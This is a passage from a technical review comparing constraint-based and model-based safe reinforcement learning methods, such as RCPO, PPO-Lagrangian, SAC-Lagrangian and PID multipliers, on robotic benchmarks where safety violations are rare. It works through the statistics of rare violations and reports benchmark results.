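# Constraint-based and model-based safe reinforcement learning compared on robotic benchmarks with rare safety costs

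## Safe reinforcement learning when violations are rare

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical score for the result. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play Go and control robot hands, mostly in simulators. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep harmful events, such as collisions, below a limit, preferably during training as well as after it.

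Learning by trial and error makes it hard to keep violations rare during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test tasks, gives the example of an untrained factory arm that may flail at random and hit someone working nearby. The flailing would harm nobody in a simulator, but simulators imitate people and very complex systems badly. Ray, Achiam and Amodei therefore expected training to move into the real world, as they wrote in the paper behind the announcement, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

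Researchers have taken two main approaches to the problem. Constraint-based methods build the safety limit into the learning rule, usually as a penalty whose size changes during training. Model-based methods learn to predict how the world responds to actions, so the agent can foresee violations. Comparing the two is hardest when violations are rare, because almost none of the robot's experience then contains information about danger.

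### A robot among hazards

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark built on OpenAI's original. In one of its tasks, a small robot called Car drives on a flat floor. Two of its wheels have motors and a third rolls freely, so it must coordinate both motors to turn or drive straight. The goal is a green circle, and each time the robot reaches it, a new goal appears elsewhere. Other circles are hazards, which the robot can drive across but should not.

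The robot's policy, which turns sensor readings into actions, is a neural network that outputs a force for each driven wheel. At each step the robot receives a reward, which is positive when it has moved towards the goal and includes a bonus on arrival. The sum of rewards over an episode is the return. A separate cost is 1 in any step that the robot spends in a hazard and 0 otherwise. Most algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates from the current state how much return is still to come, and many add a cost critic that does the same for future cost. A good cost critic gives a high estimate when the robot is speeding towards a hazard, even though the cost is still 0 until the robot reaches it.

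Ji and colleagues trained this robot with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that ignores cost. The trained robot drove through any hazards in its way, with a return of 32.57 and a cost of 58.91 per episode. PPO-Lagrangian, the same algorithm with an adjustable penalty on cost, reduced the cost to 9.84 but also cut the return by more than half, to 14.57. The cost limit was 25, so the robot used less than half of what it was allowed.

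### The formal problem and the kinds of limit

A simpler design would subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each step in a hazard. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty leads to which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. They also object that a penalty that produces the right behaviour by the end of training does not keep the robot safe during training.

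OpenAI illustrated the difference between fixed penalties and constraints with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed, high enough pay makes reckless driving worthwhile. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The designer no longer has to guess the right fine, but the adjustment takes time, and the car keeps colliding while the fine is too low.

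The standard formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states *s*, a set of actions *a*, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a cost function and a limit *d*. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend on the current state and action alone, with no need for earlier history. The problem is to find the policy π that achieves the following:

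maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step *t*, *T* is the last step of the episode, and E is the average over all the episodes that π could produce. A CMDP may have several cost functions with a limit on each, but Ray and colleagues combined all dangers into one cost function. Some papers also discount, which means they give later steps slightly less weight.

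That formula limits only the average cost, so very different patterns of violation can satisfy it. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, a robot meets the limit if it spends 25 steps in hazards every episode, or if it avoids hazards for 39 episodes and spends the whole of the fortieth in one. Other kinds of limit distinguish between these two patterns.

| Kind of limit | Condition on the policy | What it still permits over 1,000 steps |
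|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average total cost is at most *d* | With *d* = 25, one episode in 40 spent entirely in a hazard |
| Chance constraint | Total cost reaches *k* with probability at most *δ* | With *k* = 1 and *δ* = 0.01, one episode in 100 with any amount of violation |
| Conditional value at risk | Average cost over the worst share *α* of episodes is at most *d* | With *α* = 0.05 and *d* = 25, an average of 25 violating steps in the worst twentieth of episodes |
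| Per-state limit | Expected cost of the next action is at most *d* in every state | With *d* = 0.01, an average of 10 violating steps in every episode |
| Zero violations | Any violation has probability 0 | No violation |

The first two rows are related because, if every violation costs at least 1, the probability of a violation in an episode cannot exceed the expected cost. An expected-cost limit of 0.01 therefore keeps that probability at or below 1%, while a limit of 25 does not constrain it, since no probability exceeds 1. At a limit of 0, the expected-cost limit is equivalent to the zero-violation requirement, because costs are never negative and so can average zero only if they are zero with probability 1. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this equivalence to turn the zero-violation problem into an ordinary CMDP.

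Tasks with the same average cost can differ widely in how often episodes contain violations. TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty to the TRPO learning algorithm, averaged a cost of 6.3 on each of two tasks. When the Car robot had to push a box, 89% of episodes were free of violations, but only 33% were when a simulated swimming robot had to respect a speed limit. Dividing the average cost by the share of episodes with violations gives roughly 57 violating steps per such episode for the Car and about 9 for the swimmer.

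Wagner and colleagues hold that a positive limit suits only soft constraints, such as battery use or wear, because no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. Most researchers still constrain the expected cost. In *CRAX*, a newer and much faster benchmark, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) describe this as the most widely adopted formulation, and they keep the limit of 25. Convenience probably explains much of its use, because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so the methods that raise return can also lower cost. Even with this easier formulation, none of the seven constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tested came out best across their tasks.

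### Enforcing the limit and gathering experience

"Constraint-based" and "model-based" describe different aspects of a method rather than competing approaches. One aspect is how the method enforces the cost limit. It may weight cost by a Lagrange multiplier and raise that weight while cost is above the limit. It may restrict each policy update to changes that should keep cost within the limit. Or it may check each action as it is chosen and block those that look dangerous.

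The methods also differ in where their experience comes from. A model-free method learns only from steps that the robot has taken in its environment. A model-based method uses those steps to train a predictor of what happens next, then plans or trains on the predictions. In most of the experiments, the environment is itself a simulator. The learned model is a separate approximation of it, built from data without access to the simulator's code.

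Any way of enforcing the safety limit can be combined with experience from either the environment or a learned model. PPO-Lagrangian applies a multiplier to steps from the environment. SafeDreamer applies one to steps generated by a learned world model, so it is both constraint-based and model-based. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot-learning method that also uses a learned model but rejects dangerous plans instead of using a multiplier. If such a method outperforms PPO-Lagrangian, the cause may be the learned model, the rejection of dangerous plans, or more careful tuning. Only an experiment that changes one part and holds the others fixed can separate these explanations, and there are too few such experiments.

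There is good reason to expect learned models to help when violations are rare. PPO and similar methods update the policy on a fresh batch of experience, then discard the batch. Once the policy is fairly safe, new batches contain few violations, so the robot has few examples of what to avoid. Ray and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of model-free methods that do not store past experience, because such methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They named memory and learned models as the promising solutions. Thananjeyan and colleagues go further and write that model-free methods cannot anticipate violations at all, because they learn reactive policies.

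That last claim seems too strong, because a cost critic does forecast danger, even if it reduces the future to one number learned from past violations. Models also have a problem when their training data contains no violations, since they then have no examples of what a violation looks like. SAVED avoids this because a person supplies a test for whether a state breaks the constraint, so the model only has to predict positions. A method that must also learn the cost needs examples of violations. Wagner and colleagues add that methods which look ahead and intervene typically need accurate models and can require a lot of computation.

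### Planning by the cross-entropy method

Many model-based methods choose actions with the cross-entropy method, a search that starts from random guesses and narrows them down. In the version that Thananjeyan and colleagues use, each decision goes roughly as follows:

1. From the current state, the planner draws many candidate sequences of *H* actions from a bell curve.
2. It runs each sequence through the learned model several times, because the model's predictions are partly random.
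3. It discards the sequences whose simulated runs break the constraint too often, and scores the rest by their average result.
4. It shifts and narrows the bell curve to fit the best-scoring sequences, and repeats the first three steps a few times.
5. The robot carries out only the first action of the final plan, observes where it has ended up, and plans again.

The veto in step 3 is a chance constraint. The designer chooses a probability β, and the planner drops any sequence that violates the safety constraint in more than a fraction 1 − β of its simulated runs. With β at 0.9 and 20 runs per sequence, three runs with violations are enough to rule a sequence out. The learned model does not enforce safety by itself, because without the veto the planner would score sequences by reward alone.

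The model in SAVED consists of five neural networks, each trained on a different random resampling of the data. Their predictions differ more where data are sparse, so the simulated runs spread out and more of them enter forbidden regions. This makes the planner more cautious in places where the robot has little data. The method works only to the extent that the networks disagree where their predictions are unreliable, and all five can make the same error.

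Short plans can also miss danger that lies beyond their last step. A racing car that plans only a few steps ahead may enter a bend too fast to get round it, even though every step of the plan looked safe. SAVED adds a critic's estimate of what happens after each plan ends. The chance constraint also covers only *H* steps, so a robot that replans 1,000 times in an episode can satisfy a 99% condition at each decision and still have a violation in far more than 1% of its episodes.

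### Sparse costs and the arithmetic of rare events

"Sparse cost" has two meanings in this literature. Thananjeyan and colleagues follow control engineers in minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward. Their cost is 1 at every step until the robot completes the task and 0 afterwards. It is sparse in information because, until the task is complete, it doesn't show how close the robot is to finishing. Wagner and colleagues use cost to count safety violations, and call it sparse when it is zero in nearly all steps. They list sparse cost among the likely reasons why no method they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. From here on, "sparse cost" means that violations are rare.

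Suppose a policy violates a safety constraint in 1% of its episodes, each independent of the others. The chance of seeing no violations in 100 episodes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A clean record over 100 episodes is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even a policy with a 3% violation rate would complete 100 episodes without a violation about one time in twenty.

Measuring the rate takes much longer than catching one violation. After *n* episodes, an estimate of a true rate *p* has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of √(p(1 − p)/n). To bring that down to 20% of *p* when *p* is 0.01 requires

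n = (1 − p) / (0.2² × p) = 0.99 / 0.0004 ≈ 2,500 episodes.

At 1,000 steps per episode, the 2,500 episodes needed to evaluate a single policy take 2.5 million steps, excluding training. A violation rate of one in 1,000 would need about 25,000 episodes. Distinguishing a policy with a 1% violation rate from one with a 2% rate is a little easier, but a gap of two standard errors still requires about 1,200 episodes of each.

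Evaluations usually use far fewer episodes. Tomilin and colleagues average over 128 episodes for each final policy, which is ample for estimating an average cost near 25. But a policy that violates the constraint in 1% of episodes would have a 28% chance of showing no violations in 128 episodes.

The same problem affects training. Ray and colleagues updated the policies of their simpler robots on batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. If 1% of episodes contained a violation, 74% of such batches would contain none. The measured cost would then be a poor signal for adjusting a multiplier meant to hold the expected cost at 0.01 per episode. In batches without a violation, it would be zero and the multiplier would fall. In the others, it would be at least 1/30, more than three times the limit, and the multiplier would jump.

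Rare violations are also a problem for planners, which can miss them in simulation. If a plan has a 1% chance of disaster, twenty simulated runs will show nothing wrong 82% of the time. An advantage of having a model is that the planner can simulate more runs, which takes computing time but doesn't damage the robot. However, extra simulation reduces only random error, so it won't correct a model that is mistaken about the danger itself.

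### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Most comparisons in this field use tasks derived from Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019. It runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo and has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car is the wheeled robot from the example above. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

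Each robot can face three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a series of target circles. In Button, it must touch whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it moves a box to a target. The dangers include hazards, which are areas on the floor that offer no resistance; vases, which are fragile objects the robot can knock aside; pillars, which are solid; and gremlins, which are moving objects the robot has to dodge. Pressing the wrong button in the Button task also counts as a violation.

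Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no dangers and is used to check that a robot can learn the task at all. Level 1 has some dangers and level 2 has many, which gives 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route. Rewards are dense, with credit for each bit of progress. The cost is 1 for a step with any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise.

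Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, using episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. They left the choice of limit to whoever designs the system rather than making it part of the tasks, but later researchers have largely adopted 25.

Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium partly because the software that connected Safety Gym to its simulator received no updates after 2021. They kept Safety Gym's three robots and added a racing car and a four-legged Ant. New tasks include Circle, where the robot earns reward by circling inside a boundary that it must not cross, and a family of Velocity tasks, where running faster earns more reward but exceeding a speed limit incurs a cost. They also added camera-only tasks, tasks for several agents, and a library of 16 algorithms. Comparisons between Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium scores need some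 care because the Point and Car robots differ slightly between the two, having been adjusted to stop them from shaking.

The limit of 25 violating steps in 1,000 allows the robot to spend 2.5% of its time in violation, so violations here are far more common than factory accidents. On the Car's level 1 Goal task, PPO, which ignores danger, collected a cost of 58.91, and meeting the limit requires cutting that by a little more than half. On level 2 of the same task, PPO's cost was 215.74, so the limit is much harder to meet. On Doggo's level 1 Push task, PPO's cost was 32.70, which is already close to the limit. The cost also reflects the time spent in violation more than the number of incidents. One slow crossing of a hazard may add cost for dozens of steps, while a brief touch on a vase may add it for one.

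These benchmarks are still the best basis for comparing the two approaches. But a method that holds the cost at 25 has only shown that it can manage frequent, minor violations, and it may not be able to learn from one violation in 100 episodes. The experiments that come closest to testing this either set the cost limit to zero or count the episodes with no violation.

### How experiments measure success

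Final return and final cost are averages per episode at the end of training. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that exceeds the cost limit below every policy that stays within it, and compare returns only among the latter. This rule is clear but can be harsh. On the Car's level 1 Goal task in Safety-Gymnasium, TRPO-Lagrangian reached a return of 27.49 at a cost of 27.28. It ranks below PPO-Lagrangian, which had a return of 14.57, because its cost exceeded the limit by about two steps in 1,000, a difference that may well be noise.

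Cost rate is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps, so with episodes of 1,000 steps, an average cost of 25 per episode gives a rate of 0.025. Ray and colleagues preferred it to total cost because it allows comparison between runs of different lengths. They also acknowledged that a very long run can have a low rate despite a dangerous start, and that a policy that alternates between safe and unsafe behavior can have the same rate as a steady one.

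The length of the training run matters a great deal when comparing model-free with model-based methods. A robot that trains for 10 million steps at a cost rate of 0.025 spends 250,000 steps in violation. One that trains for only a million steps at twice that rate spends 50,000, a fifth as many. On a physical robot, the total better reflects the damage that has to be repaired, so it is worth calculating whenever a paper gives enough information.

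Safety probability is the share of episodes with no violation. It can be low even when the average cost is acceptable. On the level 2 Goal task with the Point robot, Wagner and colleagues' own method averaged a cost of 18, well below the usual limit, but only 68% of its episodes were free of violations. An episode with one violating step counts the same as one with 500. The measure also favors overly cautious robots, since a robot that never moves will seldom touch anything. Wagner and colleagues therefore report it alongside a "safe reward", the average return after setting the return of every episode with a violation to zero.

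## Reward Constrained Policy Optimization: a penalty weight adjusted during training

Simulated walking robots often learn under several penalties at once, such as penalties for using too much energy or hitting the floor too hard. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) presents a rule for adjusting a penalty's coefficient, its weight against the reward, during training. The method, RCPO, uses no learned model. Many later constraint-based methods use the same principle.

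### From the cost limit to a penalised reward

Let J_R be the expected return of a policy, J_C its expected cost and *d* the cost limit. Tessler and colleagues combine them in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The best policy for a given λ makes L as large as possible, and RCPO looks for the λ at which that maximum is smallest. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L. If the policy is below the limit, lowering λ lowers L. The update rule follows directly, with a step size η:

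λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

While λ is fixed, λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy maximises the expected sum of the penalised reward, *r* − λ*c*. With λ at 2, a step that earns 0.5 for progress but lies inside a hazard counts as −1.5. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on this reward, which explains much of the method's appeal.

The standard Lagrangian approach measures the penalised return over whole episodes, and the resulting updates are noisy. RCPO instead trains a critic on the penalised reward. One round of training goes as follows:

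1. The robot acts, and the algorithm computes *r* − λ*c* for each step with the current λ.
2. The critic moves its estimate V(s) for the current state towards *r* − λ*c* + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state and γ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.
3. The policy update makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it turned out worse.
4. At the end of the episode, the algorithm compares the measured cost with *d* and adjusts λ.

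The critic thus estimates the discounted return minus λ times the discounted cost. Step 4 uses the cost the robot actually incurred instead of the critic's estimate, so the method can handle constraints that a critic cannot learn step by step, such as a limit on average torque over an episode.

### Why the three parts learn at different speeds

The critic must update fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier λ slowest. A critic estimates the value of one policy under one penalty, so its target moves whenever either changes. The policy in turn needs an up-to-date critic and a nearly constant penalty. If λ changes too quickly, it keeps rising while the policy is still adapting to the last increase, and overshoots.

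In the proof, the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's shrinks towards zero. The step sizes shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so the parameters can move any distance, and fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so the noise dies out. In the robot experiments, the multiplier's learning rate was 600 times smaller than the policy's, as the theory suggests, but the critic's, which should have been larger than the policy's, was half its size.

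Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that when the multiplier adjusts slowly, the robot may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

### The convergence theorem and its assumption

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges, with probability 1, to a policy that meets the cost limit. The main assumption is that every local minimum of the discounted cost, meaning a policy whose cost no small change can reduce, satisfies the constraint. Their example is a robot with a limit on average torque. Applying no torque satisfies the limit, and the guarantee holds if small reductions in torque lead there from any starting policy.

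The assumption fails if training can get stuck at an unsafe policy. For example, a legged robot might learn to fall over inside a hazard. If small changes to its joint commands leave it lying there, the slope of its cost is zero, and multiplying by a larger λ has no effect. Tessler and colleagues say that in such cases the constraint acts only as a penalty, with its strength limited by the designer's cap on λ.

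It can also fail when the critic discounts cost but the constraint does not. With γ at 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. A policy that delays its violations can therefore have a near-zero estimated cost from the starting state and still exceed the limit. Tessler and colleagues suggest going back to whole-episode measurements when this happens, though this makes the updates noisier.

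Even when the assumption holds, the theorem applies only to the final policy. It does not bound violations during training or guarantee that the final policy has the highest return the limit allows.

### The original experiments

In the first test, a Mars rover had to cross a small grid world from the top left corner to the top right, and shorter routes passed more rocks. Each move went in a random direction with probability 0.05, and hitting a rock ended the episode. Tessler and colleagues limited the probability of a crash to 1% in one version and 50% in another. In both, RCPO converged faster and varied less than the standard Lagrangian approach without a penalised critic. They measured each policy over 1,024 episodes, which gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points for a crash rate of 1%.

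The second set used six simulated robots in MuJoCo. The cost was the torque applied to the motors, the limit was an average of 25%, and each run lasted a million steps. Tessler and colleagues also trained PPO with the coefficient fixed at 0, 0.00001, 0.1 or 100. The table compares RCPO with the best fixed setting that stayed within the limit.

| Robot | RCPO: torque, return | Best fixed coefficient within the limit: torque, return |
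|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24.0%, 72.7 | 100: 2.4%, 11.7 |
| Walker2d | 25.2%, 591.6 | 0: 24.6%, 3,364.1 |
| Hopper | 26.0%, 1,138.5 | 0.1: 15.7%, 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 24.3%, 606.1 | none |
| HalfCheetah | 26.7%, 1,547.1 | 0.1: 13.9%, −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2%, 1,031.5 | 0.1: 16.6%, 1,012.2 |

The results support the claim that one coefficient does not suit every robot. A value of 0.1 worked well on Ant but left HalfCheetah with no return. RCPO ended slightly over the limit on three robots. It did badly on Walker2d, where PPO with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times the return, possibly because higher torque earlier in training had raised λ, which changes slowly and so would have been slow to fall.

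The comparison covers only four fixed penalty weights between 0 and 100, so a finer search might have found better ones. Torque is a dense cost, measured at every step, so the robot experiments provide little evidence about rare violations. The rover experiment is closer to that case, but its grid world is far simpler than a robot.

### The multiplier when violations are rare

Suppose an episode costs 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 0.1. A policy that violates the constraint in exactly 10% of its episodes is at the limit, so λ should stay the same. But the algorithm can only estimate the violation rate from a batch of, say, ten episodes.

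| Violating episodes in the batch | Probability | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | −0.1η |
| 1 | 38.7% | none |
| 2 | 19.4% | +0.1η |
| 3 or more | 7.0% | +0.2η or more |

About 35% of the time, the batch contains no violations and λ falls, even though the policy has not improved. The rises are less frequent but larger, so the average change is zero. But the policy responds to each value of λ. After a run of batches without violations, the penalty is weaker, the policy update favours reward, and the robot becomes more dangerous until enough violations have pushed λ back up.

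A smaller η averages the noise over more batches, but it also delays the response to a real change in risk. Larger batches cause the same delay. With a limit of 1%, a policy at the limit would need batches of about 105 episodes to bring the share of batches with no safety cost down to 35%. At 1,000 steps per episode, each adjustment of λ would then take more than 100,000 steps.

When the cost limit is zero, the update becomes λ ← λ + η × (measured cost), and λ can never fall because measured cost is never negative. If an untrained robot has violations in half its episodes for the first 200 batches, those batches add about 100η to λ, and later batches without violations can't reduce it. A policy that keeps some randomness in its actions will usually keep some chance of a violation, so λ continues to grow. The reward then matters less and less, and the robot may end up barely moving. Designers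 can cap λ or let it decay, but a cap again requires them to choose a coefficient by hand.

### PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian is the same idea with slightly different bookkeeping. PPO works with advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The Lagrangian version combines an advantage for reward and one for cost:

A = A_R − λA_C

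*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ here as a learned price of violating the constraint. RCPO's robot experiments already used PPO, but with a single critic for the penalised reward. Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change rapidly. The algorithm can then recombine the two estimates immediately, whereas a single critic would have to relearn its estimate of the penalised reward. They also divide the whole objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't cause drastic changes to the policy. When λ is 9, for example, reward has a weight of one tenth and cost has a weight of nine tenths.

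SAC-Lagrangian applies the multiplier to SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that stores past steps in a memory called a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, write out its two updates. For states drawn from the buffer, the policy update minimises

−Q_r(s, a) + λQ_c(s, a)

plus a term that keeps the actions varied. Q_r and Q_c are the critics' estimates of future reward and cost after action *a* in state *s*. The multiplier rises when the average of Q_c is above the limit and falls when it is below. λ therefore depends on an estimate of cost instead of a count of recent violations. An old violation can still influence the estimate after many clean episodes, which eases the problem of the ten-episode batch. But an error in the cost critic now goes straight into the penalty. Even under a limit of zero, λ can fall if the critic's output happens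 to be negative.

### Oscillation and PID control

The plain update tends to make cost swing around the limit. λ keeps rising while cost is too high, so it is highest when cost comes down to the limit. The strong penalty then pushes cost well below the limit, and λ falls, reaching its lowest value when cost climbs back to the limit. Stooke and colleagues recognised this pattern from control engineering, where integral controllers, which respond only to accumulated error, are known to oscillate.

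Their remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_C,previous))

The integral I is the running total of J_C − d, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. The proportional term responds to the current excess, so the penalty drops as soon as cost does. The derivative term responds to rising cost and can act before cost reaches the limit. When K_P and K_D are zero, the rule reduces to the plain update.

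Stooke and colleagues tested this on four Safety Gym tasks. On the four-legged Doggo's level 2 Goal task, with a cost limit of 50, proportional control removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of K_I. Raising K_I alone also removed it, but made λ swing between extremes and lowered the return. On Doggo's level 1 Button task, the derivative term kept cost from overshooting the limit.

Later results for PID control are mixed. The *Case Study* for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, reports that PID control markedly reduced the extreme costs of PPO-Lagrangian over 10 million steps. But *Saute RL* (2022), which tested another way of enforcing the limit, found no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On its Car Goal task, PID control had a lower average cost (13.72 against 16.65) but a higher 99th-percentile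 cost (83 against 64). *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller, partly because PID control needs retuning for each environment.

All these controllers address delay, but they don't address the shortage of information that rare violations create. In the ten-episode example, the proportional term would lower λ after every batch without violations and raise it after every batch with two, even though the batches differ only by chance. Stooke and colleagues smooth their measurements to reduce this noise, but smoothing brings back some of the delay. When the limit is zero, the proportional term can shrink after a violation, but the integral term still never falls.

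### Fixed against automatic multipliers

A direct way to judge an automatic multiplier is to compare it with many fixed ones. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on four level 1 navigation tasks with the Point robot and four Velocity tasks with legged or running robots, all from Safety-Gymnasium. They trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, then with multipliers adjusted by the plain update and by PID control. Each setting had ten runs of 35 million steps, and the whole study took 2,480 runs.

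Multipliers are hard to compare across tasks because they depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward were ten times larger, λ would have to be ten times larger too. Spoor and colleagues removed this dependence with a method from Stooke and colleagues, which rescales the cost part of each policy update to the same size as the reward part. When λ is 1, both parts have equal influence on every task.

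The best fixed multiplier still varied widely between tasks, from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button at a cost limit of 25. It also depended on the limit. On Goal, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 roughly doubled the best multiplier, from 2.31 to 4.67, and the return fell by three quarters.

| Task and cost limit | Best fixed λ | Fixed: return, cost | Plain update: return, cost | PID: return, cost |
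|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 25 | 0.80 | 45.2, 4.8 | 41.8, 19.9 | 46.1, 23.4 |
| Goal, 25 | 2.31 | 23.8, 25.5 | 22.8, 25.5 | 24.7, 30.8 |
| Goal, 10 | 4.67 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 |
| Button, 25 | 4.33 | 3.8, 14.1 | 5.6, 26.7 | 5.4, 24.9 |
| Push, 25 | 0.73 | 5.0, 28.1 | 4.4, 25.4 | 5.5, 20.4 |
| Walker2d Velocity, 25 | 1.19 | 2,669, 3.0 | 3,128, 22.6 | 3,132, 29.8 |

The plain update did well. At a limit of 25, its average cost exceeded the limit on four of the eight tasks, but never by more than 3, and its return was often close to or above that of the best fixed multiplier. The fixed results are a useful reference, but an automatic method can beat them because Spoor and colleagues chose the "best" multiplier from smoothed curves. On Circle, for example, the agent incurred less than a fifth of the permitted cost with the chosen multiplier.

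PID control was less reliable at the tighter limit of 10, where it exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, possibly because of its settings. Spoor and colleagues used a single configuration, with K_I at 0.0001 and no derivative term, and adjusted λ once every 20,000 steps. Over 1,750 adjustments, a cost that stayed 17 above the limit would raise λ by only about 3, which may be too slow for a task whose best multiplier is 4.67. They conclude that neither update is consistently better and recommend testing every method at several cost limits.

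The automatic update also avoids the search for the best fixed multiplier, which took 250 training runs per task. A physical robot would commit violations in every one of those runs. However, even the tightest limit in the study allowed ten violating steps per episode, and each adjustment used 20 episodes, so the algorithm had plenty of violations to measure.

### Learning from stored experience

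On-policy methods, such as PPO-Lagrangian, discard each batch after use. SAC-Lagrangian is off-policy, meaning it reuses old steps, so it needs less data and therefore causes fewer violations during training.

Liu and colleagues compared off-policy and on-policy methods on the Point robot's level 1 Goal task, with a cost limit of 25. After 3 million steps, the off-policy method SAC-Lagrangian had an average return of 20.6 at a cost of 21.3. The on-policy methods CPO and CUP, which correct each policy update to respect the limit, had reached only 7.1 and 9.9 at similar costs. In the Spoor study, PPO-Lagrangian took 35 million steps to reach a return of 22.8. The two studies used different software and settings, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a more than tenfold gap in data. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also matched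 the return of on-policy methods, including RCPO, with far fewer samples than the 5 million steps they gave those methods.

On-policy training has advantages besides providing more data. In a preliminary test on the Circle task, Spoor and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian reached better combinations of return and cost than SAC-Lagrangian. Off-policy results also vary more between runs. On the HalfCheetah Velocity task, with a cost limit of 25, Liu and colleagues measured an average cost of 195 for SAC-Lagrangian, with a standard deviation of 389.

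One cause is that off-policy methods tend to underestimate cost. Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 1, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Each estimate is right on average, but the policy update favours the action with the lower estimate, and the lower of the two averages 0.75. The critic then uses such estimates as targets for earlier states, so the error can build up. Wu and colleagues ran SAC-Lagrangian policies for 100 episodes and found that the critic's estimates were much lower than the real costs.

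An error of this kind does more harm in a cost critic than in a reward critic. A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly for the policy update to choose between them. The multiplier update compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25, for example, an estimate of 20 for a true cost of 30 lowers λ when it should rise.

Wu and colleagues train several cost critics from different starting weights and estimate cost as the critics' average plus a multiple of their disagreement, which deliberately raises the estimate where it is uncertain. Without this margin, their method had many more violations and never met the limit on two of the navigation tasks. They combine the margin with an augmented Lagrangian, an extra penalty that steadies training near the limit. *COP-Q* (2026) reports that such cautious estimates made SAC-Lagrangian safer but slower to gain return.

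The correction is weakest when violations are rare. On a level 2 Button task, Wu and colleagues found that their raised estimate still did not exceed the true cost early in training, and they attribute this to the sparse cost. Critics trained on almost no violations can all rate a state as safe, so the differences between their estimates add little. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) instead keeps a memory of unsafe states and adds a cost when the robot comes near one, but this works only after the robot has encountered such states.

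Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, reached a similar conclusion from their own method, COX-Q, which corrects the critics and limits risky exploration. On navigation tasks, the exploration rule made almost no difference. The critics underestimated cost early in training and the robot exceeded its cost limit, so Li and colleagues identify underestimation as the main bottleneck when costs are sparse. Reusing data more heavily didn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues had updated their networks 20 times per step on most tasks, using the robot's speed as a continuous cost in the Velocity tasks. With costs of 0 or 1, Li and colleagues found that this many updates quickly made the policy too cautious, and they returned to one update per step.

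They also tested a near-zero limit in a driving simulator. A collision or other serious error had a safety cost of 10, and the limit was 0.01 per episode, which allows about one such error in 1,000 episodes. Over roughly 512,000 training steps in each of three traffic scenarios, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier had 14,179 collisions and departures from the road, and SAC-Lagrangian had 5,290. Each figure comes from a single run per scenario. After training, SAC-Lagrangian made a serious error in 2.7% of test episodes at the intersection. COX-Q reduced that to 0.7%, about seven times the rate the limit allowed.

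## Constrained methods under a zero-violation target and with large data budgets

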